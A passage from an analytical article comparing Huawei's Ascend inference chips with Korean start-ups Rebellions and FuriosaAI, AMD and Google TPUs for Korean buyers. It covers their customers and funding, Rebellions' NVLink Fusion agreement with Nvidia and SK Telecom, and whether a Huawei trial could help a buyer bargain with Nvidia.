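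RNGD is a smaller chip designed to save electricity. It delivers about 2.8 trillion FP8 operations a second per watt, compared with 1.3 trillion for the Atlas 350. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would not fit in its 48 GB of memory, so a customer would have to split it across at least two cards. Three RNGD cards use 540 watts and offer almost twice the Atlas 350's FP8 rate and more than three times its bandwidth, though communication between the cards would take up some of that.

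These are peak figures, and no public test seems to have run the same model on a Korean chip and a 950PR. Huawei also has advantages that the table leaves out. The 950PR supports FP4, which can speed up prefill. Huawei's range includes a training chip, and DeepSeek has helped to write software for it. Huawei's biggest advantage is production volume. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, many more than either start-up has shown it can sell. Korean chipmakers therefore have more reason to worry about Huawei's prices, volume and complete systems than about the speed of its inference chip.

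### Customers and money for the start-ups

Both Korean companies have a named Korean customer, which Huawei lacks for the Ascend 950. SK Telecom has installed 40 servers with eight Rebel100 cards each, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom deploys 40 servers powered by South Korean AI chips*. The servers run parts of its "Everyone's AI" service and internal agents for tasks such as tax, accounting and security. The 320 cards have a combined peak FP8 performance of about 640 PFLOPS, roughly two-thirds that of a 1,024-chip SuperPod, although they do not form one tightly linked machine.

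SK Telecom has an interest in Rebellions' success. Rebellions merged with Sapeon, SK Telecom's chip company, in 2024, and the SK group holds shares in the combined business. SK Telecom's order shows that the hardware can do commercial work, but an order from an unrelated company would be better evidence that Rebellions can win an open competition.

FuriosaAI's best-known customer is LG AI Research, which approved RNGD in 2025 for running its EXAONE models after months of testing. LG AI Research reported 2.25 times the performance per watt of the GPUs it used for comparison. Earlier that year, FuriosaAI had rejected an $800 million takeover offer from Meta. In January 2026, FuriosaAI received its first mass-produced batch of 4,000 cards, less than half the number of GPUs in the government's June purchase.

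Investors have continued to support Rebellions, which raised $250 million in 2025 at a valuation of about $1.4 billion, and about $400 million in March 2026 at roughly $2.3 billion, with a government-backed fund among the investors. Huawei spent about $18 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than 25 times the two rounds combined.

### Rebellions joins Nvidia's platform

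Neither start-up appears to have commented publicly on Huawei's Korean launch. Rebellions' clearest strategic move since then was to sign a memorandum of understanding with SK Telecom and Nvidia on 9 November 2026. The three companies plan to connect Rebellions' next chip, the Rebel R200, to Nvidia's GPUs, according to *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)* (안, 박 and 권, 2026), which gives no quantity, price or delivery date.

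The connection will use NVLink Fusion, which opens Nvidia's fast links to other companies' chips. Rebellions will also use Nvidia's standard rack design and its suppliers. Park Sung-hyun, the start-up's chief executive, said that copying Nvidia's links, switches and rack systems would take three or four years and an enormous amount of money. In his view, Korea can have AI under national control without making every component, as long as Korean companies hold important parts of the chain and control the data and infrastructure.

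SK Telecom wants to sell tokens. Companies and public bodies would send requests over the internet and pay for the answers, without having to buy the chips. Jung said that having to buy NPUs and build their own data centres would be a very high barrier for ordinary companies. The service would run Korean models, including SK Telecom's A.X K2, in Korean data centres.

This plan responds to two of Huawei's selling points. Huawei offers a complete system, and Rebellions could now offer its chip inside one. Huawei also appeals to companies that cannot afford large Nvidia clusters, and SK Telecom would let them pay only for what they use. Customers would use an ordinary software interface and would not need to know which chip produced each answer, so they would avoid much of the work of switching from CUDA.

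But the agreement makes Rebellions a less independent alternative to Nvidia. A customer that chose the R200 system would still depend on Nvidia's links and rack design, and would pay Nvidia part of the price even though the accelerator comes from a competitor. FuriosaAI, AMD and Huawei remain more distinct choices for a Korean company whose main aim is to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

### AMD and Google

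A Korean company that wants a second supplier can buy from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in GPUs, instead of Huawei or a start-up. AMD's MI355X has 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 8 TB/s, nearly six times the Atlas 350's. Its software, ROCm, is less widely used than CUDA, but AMD designed it to make CUDA programs easier to adapt. Buyers of AMD's chips also avoid the legal problem that the US guidance creates for Ascend.

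Google's TPUs are another option, mainly for companies willing to rent. They have run very large models for years, and Google supplies the software. Customers who rent give up control of the hardware and may have to send data abroad if the right chips are not available in Korea. Both American companies offer a way to depend less on Nvidia but not on the US government, so Huawei still appeals to buyers whose main worry is US policy. However, few Korean buyers with American customers or suppliers could choose Huawei for that reason without taking on a larger risk.

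### Winning sales or helping buyers bargain

A company can use a quotation and a short trial of Huawei's chips to seek a discount from Nvidia, even if it never adopts them. Suppose it plans to spend 100 billion won on Nvidia systems. A 5% discount would save it 5 billion won. The trial would cost about 330 million won, with about 130 million for eight 950PR cards at the September price in China and about 200 million for two engineers working for six months. The trial would therefore pay for itself on average if it had a one-in-fifteen chance of securing that discount.

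The chance may be smaller than that. A threat to buy elsewhere works when the supplier needs the order, and Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else while they are scarce. In August 2026, a month after the news of Huawei's plans for Korea, Nvidia told customers of price increases above 15%. It also knows about the software work, electricity use and US rules that make an Ascend purchase unlikely. The trial also carries some legal risk. A quotation from AMD would be a safer and more believable threat.

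Naver is an example of a Korean company that explored an alternative to Nvidia without leaving it. In 2024 it began working with Intel on software for Intel's Gaudi accelerators. The following year it became the largest Korean customer in Nvidia's 260,000-chip plan. The work with Intel did not lead to a comparable order for Gaudi, and it is not publicly known whether it helped Naver negotiate with Nvidia.

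Small sales are possible. The most plausible buyer is a company with few American ties, a single inference task and engineers who already use DeepSeek's tools. It might buy a few 950PR cards through a distributor without ever announcing it. A SuperPod sale would be harder to hide and would need much more preparation. Job advertisements for CANN engineers or a data-centre contract that specifies Huawei's cabinets would be better evidence of a purchase than another report that the chips are on sale.
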